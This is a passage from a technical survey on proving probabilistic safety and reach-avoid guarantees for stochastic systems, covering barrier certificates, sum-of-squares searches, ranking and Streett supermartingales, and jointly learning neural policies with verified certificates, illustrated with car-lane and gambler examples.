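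This ideal function is about 0.03 just inside the edge of the lane and jumps to 1 just outside. A continuous barrier must already equal 1 at the edge, which overstates the risk there about thirtyfold. Computing $\tau$ is about as hard as computing the risk itself, so in practice one looks for a simple function with a similar shape.

### From stability theory to barrier certificates

Chen and colleagues trace the finite-horizon argument to Harold Kushner's book *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967). Stability theory is the study of whether a system settles down, and its main tool is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory. With random disturbances, one can usually require only that this quantity decrease on average, which leads to supermartingales.

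In *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas used barrier functions to bound the probability that a system reaches an unsafe set. Their method covers stochastic systems in continuous time, including hybrid ones, which also switch between discrete modes. For polynomial systems, it computes the barrier and the bound together by convex optimization. Their later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007), covers both this setting and the worst-case one, where a barrier proves that no trajectory enters the unsafe set. Neither setting requires computing the set of states the system can reach.

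These early bounds were for an unlimited horizon. Later work, including a 2012 paper by Steinhardt and Tedrake, turned to finite horizons.

### Searching for a polynomial

A search for a barrier usually starts from a template, such as all polynomials of degree 4, and looks for suitable coefficients. Each barrier condition then says that some polynomial is nonnegative at infinitely many points. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For the car with $B=x^4$ and $c=9/640$, a single square is enough:

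$$B(x)+c-\mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]=\frac{15}{16}\left(x^2-\frac1{20}\right)^2.$$

The right side can't be negative, so the growth condition holds for every $x$.

Finding such decompositions is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem for which good solvers exist. Most conditions only have to hold in some region, such as the lane, where $1-x^2\ge0$. To prove that a polynomial $p$ is nonnegative there, it is enough to find a sum of squares $s$ such that $p(x)-s(x)(1-x^2)$ is also a sum of squares, since the subtracted term is nonnegative inside the lane. The solver optimizes the coefficients of $B$, the multipliers such as $s$, and the growth $c$ together to minimize the final bound.

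Expectations are easy to compute for polynomial dynamics because they depend only on the moments of the noise. For zero-mean normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, Chen and colleagues give the $n$-th moment as zero when $n$ is odd and $1\cdot3\cdots(n-1)\,\sigma^n$ when $n$ is even. The term 3/256 in the car's quartic is the fourth moment, $3\sigma^4$.

The method requires polynomial dynamics and regions described by polynomial inequalities. For a polynomial of degree $2d$, the solver works with a matrix that has one row for each monomial of degree up to $d$, so the matrix grows quickly with the degree and the number of state variables. With six state variables, degree 4 needs 28 rows and degree 10 needs 462. With twelve variables, degree 10 needs 6,188. The solver can also miss a valid barrier, because some nonnegative polynomials, such as $1+x^2y^2(x^2+y^2-3)$, are not sums of squares.

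High-degree barriers also require knowing high-order moments of the noise. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that these moments are often poorly known when estimated from historical data, and they settle for quadratic barriers partly for this reason.

The search is even harder if the policy is also unknown, because the condition then contains products of unknown coefficients and the problem is no longer convex. A common workaround is to alternate between improving the barrier and improving the policy, but this requires a workable starting point and may not converge. For linear systems, Fochesato and colleagues avoid the alternation by solving one convex program for a quadratic barrier and a linear policy together.

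*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) includes an example that shows how much the template can matter. The system is $x'=0.5x+0.05w$, where $w$ is standard normal. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the states between 1.6 and 1.9 are unsafe. The state roughly halves at each step, so it jumps over the unsafe interval. Landing there on the first step would take noise at least nine standard deviations from its mean.

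A polynomial of degree 3 nevertheless gives a lower bound of only 0.006 on the probability that the system stays safe. Degree 6 raises the bound to 0.108 and degree 10 to 0.389. The bounds are weak at low degrees because the polynomial can't bend sharply enough to be low where the system starts, at least 1 in an unsafe interval just 0.1 away, and low again near 1, where the system lands.

The model covers only states between 0 and 3, and Oumer and colleagues freeze the system at its last position before it leaves this range. Their bound therefore does not account for unsafe states that the real system might enter after leaving the range and coming back.

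Checking a certificate can also take longer than computing it, whereas for finite models checking was the faster step. Oumer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program computed certificates in about two minutes, but a solver then spent up to six hours trying to verify them before it hit its time limit.

### Barriers as bounds on value functions

Chen and colleagues prove the finite-horizon theorem without supermartingales. Let $v_t(x)$ be the exact probability that a system in state $x$ at time $t$ is unsafe then or becomes unsafe by time $T$. Dynamic programming computes this value function backwards. At time $T$ it is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones, and at each earlier time the Bellman update gives $v_t$ from $v_{t+1}$. The claim is that

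$$v_t(x)\le B(x)+c\,(T-t)$$

for every $t$. At $t=T$ this is just the first two conditions on $B$. If it holds at $t+1$, then in any safe state

$$v_t(x)=\mathbb E[v_{t+1}(x')\mid x]\le \mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]+c\,(T-t-1)\le B(x)+c\,(T-t).$$

In unsafe states, $v_t$ is 1 and $B$ is at least 1. At $t=0$ the claim is the theorem.

Seen this way, a barrier is a cheap stand-in for the exact calculation, and one can ask at which stage it gives too much away. With $B=x^2$, the car's bound ignores the pull towards the centre. The expected next value, $x^2/4+1/16$, is at most $\tfrac{15}{16}B(x)+\tfrac1{16}$, so the margin $1-B$ keeps at least 15/16 of its value per step on average. This gives a risk of at most $1-(15/16)^{10}\approx0.476$ instead of 0.625. The general condition behind this improvement is

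$$\mathbb E[B(x')\mid x]\le \frac{B(x)}{\alpha}+\beta,$$

with two parameters in place of $c$.

Earlier theorems restricted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to keep the bound at least 1 in unsafe states at every time. The induction shows that this restriction is stronger than necessary. In any given unsafe state, the bound is monotonic in time, so it is enough to check that it is at least 1 at the first and last steps. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the restriction with this check.

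The new conditions gave only slightly tighter bounds. In one test, the state starts at −0.9 and each step multiplies it by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. The exact probability of leaving $[-1,1]$ within 50 steps is 0.2321. The best bound under the new conditions was 0.5891, compared with 0.5903 under the older martingale conditions. The new conditions are more useful because they gave valid bounds for every $\alpha$ tested, whereas each older version worked only for some.

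### Barriers that may rise between checks

A function can fail the one-step condition and still decrease over several steps. For example, if a car alternately drifts away from the centre and corrects by more than it drifted, its distance from the centre rises at every other step but falls over every pair of steps.

Anand and colleagues introduced $k$-inductive barriers for such cases in 2022. A $k$-inductive barrier may rise by up to $c$ on average in a single step, as long as it does not rise on average over $k$ steps. If it is at most $\lambda_0$ at the start, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most

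$$k\lambda_0+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,c.$$

To derive the formula, we split time into $k$ interleaved sequences of steps, the first being $0,k,2k,\dots$, the second $1,k+1,2k+1,\dots$, and so on. The barrier is a supermartingale along each sequence, and its expected starting value on the sequence that begins at step $i$ is at most $\lambda_0+ic$. Applying Ville's inequality to each sequence and adding the resulting bounds gives the formula. Unlike the finite-horizon bound, it has no time limit.

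The bound grows quickly with $k$. With $\lambda_0=0.05$ and $c=0.02$, it is 0.12 for $k=2$ but 0.45 for $k=5$. A larger $k$ helps only if it allows a much smaller $\lambda_0$ or $c$.

Oumer and colleagues relax the conditions further by using several functions in succession. The current value of each function limits the expected next value of the one after it, and only the last must satisfy a supermartingale condition. On their jumping example, two cubic polynomials prove a safety probability of at least 0.141. Three cubics, with the last one checked over two steps, raise this bound to 0.395, slightly above the bound from the single polynomial of degree 10. They found no cubic $k$-inductive barrier for this system with $k$ up to 4, so neither relaxation replaces the other. All these bounds remain far below the true safety probability, which is practically 1.

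### When a barrier must exist

When a search for a barrier function fails, the system may be too dangerous, or the search may have covered the wrong functions. We can't tell which from the failure alone, and this is a fair criticism of barrier methods.

If any function may serve as a barrier, however, the conditions themselves never prevent a tight bound. Xue (2024) proved in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* that for discrete-time systems and an unlimited horizon, a barrier with $B(x_0)\le p$ exists if and only if the true risk from $x_0$ is at most $p$. The barrier theorem shows that such a barrier implies the risk bound, and the converse holds because the true risk is itself a barrier. The same barrier works for a whole set of starting states.

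The true risk may be a discontinuous function of the starting state. Under $x'=2x$, the risk of leaving $|x|\le1$ is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else. A barrier $B$ is never below the risk, so $B(x)\ge1$ for every $x\ne0$. If $B$ is continuous, then $B(0)\ge1$ as well, so no continuous barrier can show that the origin is a safe starting point.

Here even the slightest push away from 0 makes the system unsafe. Theorems that guarantee well-behaved barriers exclude such cases by requiring some margin of safety. For systems without randomness, *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that every robustly safe ordinary differential equation has a barrier. Earlier theorems of this kind either required a technical condition on the optimization problem or covered only a restricted class of equations.

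Three papers by Xue, one with Ong, study functions used to prove that a random discrete-time system reaches a target without first becoming unsafe. The 2024 paper showed that such a function exists for a single starting state if the probability of success from that state strictly exceeds the required threshold. Its proof multiplies the value of success by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step taken to reach the target. The closer a state's success probability is to the threshold, the closer $\gamma$ may have to be to 1, so there might be no single $\gamma$ that works for every state in a set. In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue and Ong (2026) proved that there is one if the set is compact and the success probability from every state in it exceeds the threshold.

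Their function can still be discontinuous. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) replaces it with a continuous function that differs from it noticeably only on a set of tiny volume. If the noise has a bounded density, the system is unlikely to land in that set, and the safety margin covers the resulting error. A polynomial can then approximate the continuous function closely enough to satisfy the same conditions. By a theorem of Putinar, a polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitable bounded region has a sum-of-squares proof of its positivity there, so for polynomial systems the search must succeed at some degree. But the argument assumes that every state reachable in one step from the safe set lies in a bounded region, which is false if gusts are normally distributed.

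In continuous time, normal noise is less of an obstacle, because the path has no jumps and can leave the safe set only by crossing its boundary. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) covers stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts at every instant. It assumes that the safe set is bounded and has a smooth boundary, and that the noise acts in every direction. If the risk within the horizon is strictly below the threshold from every state in a compact starting set, there is a polynomial barrier that depends on state and time. When the dynamics are polynomial and the sets have suitable descriptions, a sum-of-squares search finds such a barrier at some polynomial degree.

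These theorems only partly resolve the objection, because they don't give the required degree. If a search fails at degree 10, degree 12 might work, or the system might be too dangerous for any degree to work. Proving that a system violates its specification requires a lower bound on the risk. Chen and colleagues note that reversing the inequalities in their induction gives a function that stays below the true risk. If that function exceeds the threshold at the starting state, no barrier can exist.

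## Ranking functions: proving that a safe goal is reached

A barrier function can prove that an agent avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches its goal. For example, it can prove that a delivery robot parked at its depot never slides into a pit, even though the robot delivers no parcels. A more useful requirement is a reach-avoid guarantee, which is a lower bound on the probability that the robot reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state. To prove that the robot arrives, we need a ranking function, which measures how far it still has to go.

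### From programs that stop to cars that return

Ranking functions come from computer science, where they are used to prove that programs terminate. For example, suppose a loop subtracts 1 from a whole number $n$ until $n$ is 0. The loop must end because $n$ falls at every pass and cannot fall below 0. In *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024) call a ranking function like $n$ a variant function.

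A program that tosses coins may have no quantity that falls at every step, but it may have one that falls on average. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, credit Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan with extending ranking functions to such programs. For a system with a fixed policy, a ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function $V$ for which some constant $\varepsilon>0$ satisfies

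$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]\le V(x)-\varepsilon$$

in every state outside the target. If such a function exists, the system reaches the target with probability 1. The expected number of steps is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, a bound that *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states in a more general form.

To prove this, let $T$ be the number of steps until the system reaches the target, and freeze the system there. In step $t$, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average if the system has not yet arrived, which has probability $\Pr(T>t)$. After $n$ steps,

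$$0\le\mathbb E[V(x_n)]\le V(x_0)-\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\Pr(T>t).$$

The sum is therefore at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ for every $n$. As $n$ grows, it tends to $\mathbb E[T]$, because a run that takes $T$ steps counts once for each $t$ from 0 to $T-1$. So $\mathbb E[T]\le V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, and since its mean is finite, $T$ is finite with probability 1.

Suppose the unsteered car has drifted to the edge of its lane and should return to within half a metre of the centre. By the earlier calculation for the barrier $x^2$, the function $V=x^2$ falls by $3x^2/4-1/16$ on average. This is at least 1/8 whenever $|x|\ge0.5$. From the edge, where $V=1$, the car therefore needs at most eight steps on average. (The true figure is about 1.7.)

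This calculation does not use the lane boundary at $|x|=1$. It also holds for a car that starts three metres from the centre, whether or not the car leaves its lane on the way back. From the edge, the car has a 2.3% chance of leaving the lane in its first step alone, and the ranking function does not bound this risk.

### One function for reaching and avoiding

Žikelić and colleagues combine the two kinds of proof in a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). In this section, $p$ is the required probability of success, so the tolerated risk is $1-p$. For $p<1$, a RASM is a continuous function $V$ with

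$$\begin{aligned}V(x)&\ge0&&\text{in every state,}\\ V(x)&\le1&&\text{in initial states,}\\ V(x)&\ge\tfrac{1}{1-p}&&\text{in unsafe states,}\\ \mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]&\le V(x)-\varepsilon&&\text{outside the target, wherever }V(x)\le\tfrac1{1-p},\end{aligned}$$

for some $\varepsilon>0$. If a RASM exists, then from every initial state the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least $p$.

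For $p=0.9$, $V$ must be at least 10 in unsafe states. A run starts with $V$ at most 1, so $V$ would have to rise at least tenfold for the run to end in an unsafe state, even though $V$ tends to fall at every step. For $p=0.99$, $V$ would have to rise at least a hundredfold.

Let the unsteered car start within 0.56 metres of the centre, and let the target be all positions within 0.45 metres. Take $V=10x^4$. It is at most 0.99 in the initial states and above 10 outside the lane. Between the target and the edge of the lane, it falls on average by

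$$10\left(\frac{15x^4}{16}-\frac{3x^2}{32}-\frac{3}{256}\right),$$

which is at least 0.07. The car therefore reaches the target without leaving its lane with probability at least 90%. The true probability is above 99%.

The proof uses a quantity $X_t$ that equals $V(x_t)$ until the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. From then on, $X$ is fixed at 0 in the first case and at exactly $1/(1-p)$ in the second. Neither change can put $X$ above $V$, so $X$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at every step until it is fixed.

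$X$ stops after at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average, by the argument for ranking functions, so it stops with probability 1. (The appendix of Žikelić and colleagues omits the factor $1/\varepsilon$, but the theorem still holds because it only needs a finite time.) The probability that $X$ ever reaches $1/(1-p)$ is at most $(1-p)V(x_0)\le1-p$, by Ville's inequality. In all other runs, apart from a set of probability zero, $X$ stops at 0, so the system has reached the target. It cannot have passed through an unsafe state first, because $V$ would have been at least $1/(1-p)$ there.

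Plain barriers and plain ranking functions are both special cases. If the target is empty and $\varepsilon=0$, then $(1-p)V$ is a barrier function that starts at or below $1-p$. If the target is empty and $p>0$, then $\varepsilon$ must be 0, because a positive $\varepsilon$ would force $V$ to reach $1/(1-p)$ with probability 1, which Ville's inequality rules out.

If instead there are no unsafe states and $V$ falls by $\varepsilon$ everywhere outside the target, $V$ is a ranking function and the probability of success is 1. When unsafe states exist, the definition does not cover $p=1$, because $1/(1-p)$ is undefined.

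### A target that the system may miss

Abate and colleagues use the example of a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.51, which is a good test because the exact answer is known. If the target is ruin, a gambler who starts with ten coins reaches it with probability $(49/51)^{10}\approx0.67$. No ranking function can exist for all holdings, since it would prove that ruin is certain.

Abate and colleagues therefore pick a cutoff $y$ and use two functions for holdings below it:

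$$V_0(x)=\frac{1-(49/51)^x}{1-(49/51)^y},\qquad V_1(x)=y-x.$$

$V_0$ is the exact probability of reaching $y$ coins before ruin. It is a barrier function if holdings of $y$ or more count as unsafe. $V_1$ falls by $0.51-0.49=0.02$ per bet on average. It falls as the gambler gets richer and so moves away from the target, but it still proves that the gambler cannot stay between 0 and $y$ forever. Since the gambler reaches $y$ before 0 with probability $V_0(10)$, ruin has probability at least $1-V_0(10)$.

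| Cutoff $y$ | Proved probability of ruin | Bound on the expected number of bets until 0 or $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 0.6702 | 9,500 |

The proof counts every gambler who reaches the cutoff as a failure, although some of them lose everything later. A higher cutoff makes such cases rarer, so the bound approaches the true value of 0.6703 but never equals it. A higher cutoff also increases the bound on the time.

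The set of holdings from 0 to $y-1$ is a stochastic invariant, a set of states with a known upper bound on the probability of ever leaving it. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, introduced the idea for programs that may run forever. (A system never leaves an ordinary invariant.)

One could merge the two functions into a single RASM. For $y=50$, adding $0.0001\,V_1$ to $V_0$ and rescaling the sum to equal 1 at ten coins proves ruin with probability about 0.61, almost as good as the pair. But keeping the functions separate lets one replace $V_1$ with a proof of something other than arrival.

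### Goals that recur

Many tasks have no final target. A patrol robot should visit a gate again and again, and a warehouse robot should go to its charger whenever its battery runs low. Temporal logic can express both requirements. Both are $\omega$-regular specifications, meaning that a finite automaton can check them by reading an infinite run.

The automaton serves as a memory. For the warehouse robot, it needs two states, "charge due" and "nothing due". It moves to "charge due" when the battery runs low and back to "nothing due" when the robot reaches the charger. Pairing the robot's physical state with the automaton's state gives a larger system that is still Markovian. The robot meets the specification exactly when this system visits "nothing due" infinitely often.

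Abate and colleagues use Streett automata, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets $(A,B)$. For each pair, a run must visit $A$ only finitely often or visit $B$ infinitely often. Every $\omega$-regular specification can be written as a Streett automaton. One pair is enough for the warehouse robot, where $A$ is "charge due" and $B$ is "nothing due".

To prove that a pair's condition holds with probability 1, one looks for a Streett supermartingale, a nonnegative function $V$ that behaves like a fuel gauge:

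- In $A$ but outside $B$, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average.
- In $B$, $V$ may rise, but by at most a constant $M$ on average.
- Everywhere else, $V$ does not rise on average.

On a run that visited $A$ infinitely often but $B$ only finitely often, $V$ would keep decreasing in expectation after the last visit to $B$. Since $V$ cannot become negative, such runs have probability zero.

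If the specification holds with a probability below 1, these conditions need to hold only inside a stochastic invariant, a set of states that the system stays in with probability at least $p$. If runs that stay in this set meet the specification with probability 1, the specification holds with probability at least $p$.

Abate and colleagues apply this to a gambler who should end up with at least 100 coins for good, without dropping below 10 before then. From 50 coins, the stochastic invariant gives a lower bound of 0.80 on the probability of meeting this specification. Applying the same method to the negated specification gives an upper bound of 0.83 with a cutoff of 100 and 0.81 with a cutoff of 200.

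A valid certificate may still give a useless time bound. For the lower bound, Abate and colleagues choose $V_1=1-e^{-x}$, whose guaranteed fall $\varepsilon$ is only about $2\cdot10^{-44}$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound of about $5\cdot10^{43}$ on the expected number of bets before the gambler settles.

### Two certificates for probabilities below 1

In 2025, Henzinger and colleagues also published a method for $\omega$-regular specifications with any required probability, and both groups describe theirs as the first. Henzinger and colleagues' certificate likewise has a safety part and a part for recurring visits. Their automata can allow a choice of moves, so both parts must use the same moves and control inputs, or they would be proofs about different systems.

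Their safety part exploits noise with a limited range. It needs a function $V$ that starts at or below some negative number $\eta$ and is at least 0 in every state where the specification can no longer be met. While $V$ is at most 0, it must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average, and its one-step change must stay within an interval of length $M$. The probability of failure is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,\eta\,\varepsilon}{M^2}\right).$$

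This follows from applying the barrier theorem to the function $\exp(8\varepsilon V/M^2)$. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, this function does not rise on average while $V\le0$. It is at least 1 where $V\ge0$, and its starting value is at most the bound above.

In the paper's example, a point starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a random amount drawn uniformly from −2 to 1. If it passes 100, it stays there. The specification requires the point to visit the numbers at or below 0 infinitely often. The safety function $V=\tfrac{5}{16}x-9$ has $\eta=-8$, $\varepsilon=5/32$ and $M=1$, so the failure probability is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The method would not work for the car with normally distributed gusts, because no interval contains all the one-step changes in $V$ unless $V$ itself is bounded.

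The two methods differ most in their existence theorems. Abate and colleagues proved that for every such acceptance condition and any positive margin, there is a stochastic invariant that can be used to prove a probability within that margin of the true one. In a finite system, there is an invariant that gives the exact probability.

The proof uses the probability that the condition will hold, recomputed from the current state as a run unfolds. This probability neither rises nor falls on average, and it tends to 1 in runs that meet the condition and to 0 in all others. Once it is 0, it stays 0, so in a successful run it must stay above some positive number. The invariant is the set of states where the probability is at least a small threshold. Runs that stay in this set forever succeed with probability 1, and lowering the threshold makes the probability that a run leaves the set but still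 succeeds as small as one likes. For the gambler, the probability of ruin $(49/51)^x$ exceeds a threshold exactly when the holding is below some cutoff, so these are the same sets as before.

The theorem guarantees that an invariant exists, but not that an accompanying Streett supermartingale does. Henzinger and colleagues give no existence theorem for their certificate, and they note that it may not exist even when a controller meets the specification.

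Both groups built prototypes that search for polynomials. Abate and colleagues' prototype proved that the gambler is ruined with probability at least 0.380 using degree 2, in 9 seconds, and at least 0.621 using degree 5, in 88 seconds. The second bound roughly matches the one from the hand-made certificate with a cutoff of 50. An exponential template gave an upper bound of 0.671. For two specifications of the form "if the system visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often", the lower and upper bounds matched to three decimals. The prototype also solved five control tasks that required finding a control parameter along with the certificate, each in under 13 seconds.

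The prototype of Henzinger and colleagues solved eleven tasks on two versions of their random walk, using linear functions and proving a probability of 0.9999 for each task. The fastest took 0.35 seconds and the slowest almost three minutes. In the control tasks, the noise pushes the point away from its goal and the policy has to counteract it. The probabilities are this high largely because the drift or the controller can make failure very unlikely in these systems. The walks are also much simpler than a robot with a dozen state variables, since they have only one dimension.

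### Certain arrival after an infinite expected wait

A ranking function proves that the expected arrival time is finite, so none exists when the system is certain to arrive but the expected time is infinite. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin and bets one coin at a time on fair tosses is certain to be ruined, but the expected number of bets is infinite because a few games last extremely long.

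For many physical systems this gap does not matter. If the system reaches the target within $n$ steps with probability at least $\delta$ from every state outside the target, then the expected time to reach it is at most $n/\delta$. This expected time, as a function of the state, is a ranking function with $\varepsilon=1$.

A Streett supermartingale may also fail to exist even when a program visits $B$ infinitely often. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) gives an example that involves no randomness. An outer loop sets $m$ to $n$, an inner loop counts $m$ down to 0, and the outer loop then adds 1 to $n$ and starts again. Let $A$ be the steps of the inner loop and $B$ those of the outer loop. The program visits $B$ infinitely often because every countdown ends. But each countdown is longer than the last, so a Streett supermartingale would have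 to decrease by a larger total each time, while each step in $B$ can increase it by at most $M$. No Streett supermartingale can therefore exist for this program.

Kura and Unno remove the limit on refills. The resulting certificate exists exactly when the expected number of visits to $A$ before the next visit to $B$ is finite from every state. They also define a certificate that assigns each state a probability distribution instead of a number. It exists whenever the specification holds with probability 1 from every state, but they know of no algorithm that finds such certificates.

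Their compromise is a certificate with several components in order of priority, where later components may rise when an earlier one falls. It builds on *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017), which uses such certificates to prove that programs terminate and shows how to find them in polynomial time for programs with linear arithmetic. These certificates can handle some cases where the expected wait is infinite, and Kura and Unno's prototype finds the certificates automatically.

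*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) achieves completeness using certificates whose values are ordinary numbers, at least when the states can be listed one by one. In its example, a casino lends money to a gambler, who bets on fair tosses while solvent but at worse odds while in debt. The specification is that the gambler eventually stays in debt forever, so $A$ is the set of solvent states and $B$ is empty.

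They split the proof by choosing an absorbing region, a set of states from which the probability of returning to $A$ stays below some number less than 1. Debt is such a region because, if the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.45 while in debt, the chance of recovering from a debt of one dollar is $0.45/0.55\approx0.82$, and it is lower from deeper debt. A solvent gambler is certain to fall into debt, so avoiding permanent debt requires recovering infinitely often. This has probability zero because each recovery has a probability of at most 0.82.

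Abate and Ichtchenko proved that suitable regions always exist, including in continuous state spaces. If the specification holds with a probability below 1, a stochastic invariant again brings the provable bound as close to the true probability as desired. One must still prove that the system reaches the regions with probability 1. For that step they use existing certificates that can handle infinite expected times but are complete only for countable state spaces. Their completeness result for the certificates themselves therefore does not extend to systems such as the car, whose position varies continuously.

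## Learning a policy together with its proof

The certificates for the car and the gambler are formulas short enough to check by hand. But a policy learned by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, which a sum-of-squares search cannot handle. Žikelić and colleagues therefore use a neural network for the certificate too. Their method trains a policy and a RASM together, and a separate program then checks whether the RASM is valid for that policy.

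The strongest argument for this approach is that all the difficult work happens before deployment. Training can involve any algorithm, any number of failed attempts and much guesswork, because the guarantee depends only on the final check. Only policies that pass the check are deployed, and they run without a second component to overrule them. The guarantee covers reaching the goal as well as avoiding danger, with no time limit. Failed checks are also useful because they show in which states the policy or the certificate has to change.

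### The learner and the verifier

The method alternates between a learner and a verifier. Training two interdependent networks is unstable if both start from random weights, so the learner first trains the policy alone. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The reward is 1 in the target, −1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

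The learner then adjusts the certificate $V$ and the policy $\pi$ together to minimise a loss, which measures how badly they violate the RASM conditions on a finite list of states. The loss has four terms:

- the amount by which $V$ exceeds 1 in initial states,
- the amount by which $V$ falls short of $1/(1-p)$ in unsafe states,
- the amount by which $V$ fails to decrease in expectation outside the target,
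- a penalty on networks with large Lipschitz constants.

Nonnegativity needs no term, because the last layer of the certificate network can only output positive numbers. For the expected decrease, the learner draws random disturbances $w_1,\dots,w_N$ and computes

$$\max\Big\{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N V\big(f(x,\pi(x),w_i)\big)-V(x)+\tau K,\;0\Big\},$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $\tau K$ is a safety margin whose size depends on the verifier's grid. The learner can reduce this term by reshaping $V$, or by changing the policy so that the system moves to states where $V$ is lower. In this way the search for a proof also improves the policy.

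A loss of zero does not prove that the conditions hold, because the loss covers only the listed states and replaces the expectation with a sample average. The verifier therefore checks the conditions on the whole state space. If they hold, the method returns the policy with its guarantee. Otherwise, the verifier adds the violating states, called counterexamples, to the learner's list and makes its grid finer, and the learner trains again. If time runs out before the check succeeds, the method returns "unknown", and the policy may be unsafe or just hard to certify.

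### Why a grid check covers every state

Let $\tau$ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, where distance means the sum of the differences along all axes. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. At each relevant grid point $\tilde x$, the verifier checks that $V$ falls on average by more than $\tau K$, with

$$K=L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

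To see why this is enough, take any state $x$ within $\tau$ of $\tilde x$. The policy's actions at $x$ and $\tilde x$ differ by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the state-action pairs differ by at most $(L_\pi+1)\tau$. For the same disturbance, the next states differ by at most $L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, so the expected next values of $V$ differ by at most $L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. The current value $V(x)$ can also be lower than $V(\tilde x)$ by at most $L_V\tau$. These two bounds add up to $\tau K$, so $V$ still falls on average at $x$.

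For $L_V=5$, $L_f=L_\pi=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, $K$ is 15 and the margin is $K\tau=0.15$. A certificate that decreases by 0.2 at a grid point passes the check there, but one that decreases by 0.1 fails even though it may be valid. The verifier must then repeat the check with $\tau$ below 0.0067.

With 200 points per axis, the grid has 40,000 points in two dimensions, 8 million in three and 1.6 billion in four. These counts understate the growth, because keeping the same margin in higher dimensions requires a finer grid. If every axis is two units long, 200 points are 0.01 apart, which gives $\tau=0.01$ in two dimensions. In four dimensions the same spacing gives $\tau=0.02$, because the differences along the four axes add up, and the margin doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. Keeping the margin at 0.15 takes 400 points per axis, or 25.6 billion points.

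### Bounding the expected value

The verifier also needs the expected next value of $V$ at each grid point, but there is no formula for the average of a neural network over random noise. A sample average could be too low, so the verifier computes an upper bound with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that contains it. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2a-b$ lies between −1 and 2. Applying this layer by layer gives a range that always contains the network's output, though the range is often wider than necessary.

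To bound an expectation, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells $C$ and uses the highest value of $V$ in each:

$$\mathbb E[V(x')]\le\sum_{C}\Pr(w\in C)\,\sup_{w\in C}V(x').$$

Suppose the unsteered car is 0.8 metres from the centre, the gusts are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and $V=x^2$. The next position is then between −0.1 and 0.9, and the exact expected value of $V$ is about 0.243. With two noise cells, the bound is $\tfrac12\cdot0.16+\tfrac12\cdot0.81=0.485$. Ten cells give 0.286, and a hundred give 0.247. Two cells are enough to prove a decrease here, because 0.485 is already below the present value of 0.64. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the dimension of the noise, so disturbances with several components need many more.

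The same interval arithmetic checks the conditions on initial and unsafe states, one grid cell at a time.

### The first experiments

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with two state variables each: a linear system with limited control inputs, a pendulum to be kept upright, and an agent that has to pass between two obstacles. All three had random disturbances, and each run had a time limit of three hours.

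For comparison, they trained a ranking function only for reaching the target, then worked out what it implied about safety. The safety guarantee from this simpler method depends on how much higher the function is in unsafe states than in initial ones, but nothing in the training raises it in unsafe states. They also cut the initial PPO training from 100 rounds to 20 to test whether the loop could repair the resulting policies. The table lists the highest reach-avoid probability that each method verified.

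| Task | RASM | Ranking function first | Repair of a badly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | failed |
| Obstacles | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The method found no certificate for any of the three badly trained policies when they were held fixed. When the policy could change along with the certificate, the method succeeded for two of them. This is good evidence for training policy and certificate together, though the failure on the pendulum shows that the loop needs a decent policy to start from. Differences of a few points between guarantees mean little, because the repaired policy for the linear system got a better guarantee than the policy that had trained for longer.

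### Higher probabilities from logarithms

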